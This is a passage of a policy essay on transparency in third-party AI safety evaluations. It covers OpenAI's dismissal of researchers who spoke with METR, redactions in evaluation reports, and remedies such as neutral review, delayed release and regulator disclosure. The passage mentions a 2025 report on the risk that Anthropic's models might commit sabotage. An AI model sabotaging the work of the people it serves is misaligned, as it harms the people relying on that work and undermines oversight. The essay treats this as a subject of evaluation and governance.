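The public evidence doesn't settle which side is right about the motive. OpenAI has not said which policies the researchers broke, what information they shared or whether sharing it caused any harm. It is also unclear what OpenAI had told staff about dealing with METR, or whether it had punished similar breaches unrelated to safety. That last point would be the most revealing, because OpenAI's account is more plausible if it enforces the rule against everyone than if most employees break it without consequences.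 OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individual dismissals, so its silence is consistent with either account.

The dismissals could affect evaluations even if OpenAI was justified. The researchers said they feared that how the company had talked about their departure had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. Suppose a company has a serious problem, and each of fifteen employees independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it in an interview. The evaluator will hear about it 96% of the time. If nervousness reduces each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator will hear about it only 54% of the time.

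METR can tell readers that a company removed a paragraph, but not what an interviewee chose to withhold. California's whistleblower laws don't solve this problem because they don't list private evaluators as recipients of disclosures.

### Possible remedies

The easiest improvement would be for METR to label each important redaction as a method, a measurement or an opinion, and to state whether the company had called it commercially sensitive, hazardous or both. METR's table already separates what METR could discuss from what it couldn't. The added labels would let readers see, for instance, that a company had removed many opinions but few methods. Some labels would reveal too much, as METR found when it tried to describe certain redactions, but METR could group those redactions and report only how many there were.

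A neutral reviewer could go further by reading the removed material and reporting whether the company had good reason to remove it. METR did this in 2025 for a report it didn't write, on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without the redactions, and METR (2025) judged the redactions justified on balance. The November 2026 assessment would have needed a different reviewer, because METR wrote it and had an interest in publishing as much as possible.

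A company can avoid this kind of review by leaving evidence out instead of blacking it out. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to exclude that evidence. A reviewer therefore needs to ask what evidence a report relies on, as well as what was deleted from it. The reviewer also needs some independence, since one that the company chooses and can dismiss will face the same doubts as METR.

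Delayed release would eventually make the evidence public without anyone having to settle the company's motives. A method that rivals would discover within nine months gives its owner little lead after that, and publishing it then adds little danger unless less capable developers still lack it. The company could propose a release date for each redaction and have to justify any extension. But the evidence may arrive after the decisions that depend on it. If Anthropic really is improving its models at twice the earlier rate, readers who wait six months will get evidence that is out of date by what used to be a year's progress.

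Full disclosure to a regulator would be faster, because officials could see everything at once without giving it to competitors. Unlike METR, they could also have legal power to demand more. Amodei has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has nothing like a bank regulator's authority, and disclosure to a regulator would answer that objection. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR has proposed sharing some information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It acknowledged that disclosure duties might give developers a reason not to look for risks, and that competitive information could leak.

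A regulator would also need staff who could interpret evidence that divided specialists at METR and Anthropic. The public would still have to trust judgements made in private, but at least the officials making them would answer to an elected government.

Cotra's reasons for publishing evidence show what would be lost if it were disclosed only to a regulator. AI companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because direct sharing between competitors is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists need to see the evidence to contribute and to judge whether an evaluator is any good. Delayed release would provide all these benefits, but later. A neutral reviewer would mostly help people judge the evaluator and the company.

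These remedies suit different kinds of information, so a company and its evaluator could combine them. Evidence about whether a model is dangerous now should go to a regulator immediately, along with methods the company considers too hazardous to publish. Redactions of commercial details should have an expiry date. Conclusions and expressions of doubt, such as Anthropic's private remark about exceeding a factor of two, should rarely be redacted, because they reveal little about how to build anything.

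None of this helps if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluator. Before an evaluation begins, the company could state in writing which employees may speak to the evaluator, which channels they should use and what they must not share even through those channels. It could also promise not to punish anyone for what they say within those limits, and let the evaluator publish the terms. If OpenAI and METR had published such terms, outsiders could have checked Korbak's claim that talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI could have pointed to the clause it thought he had broken.
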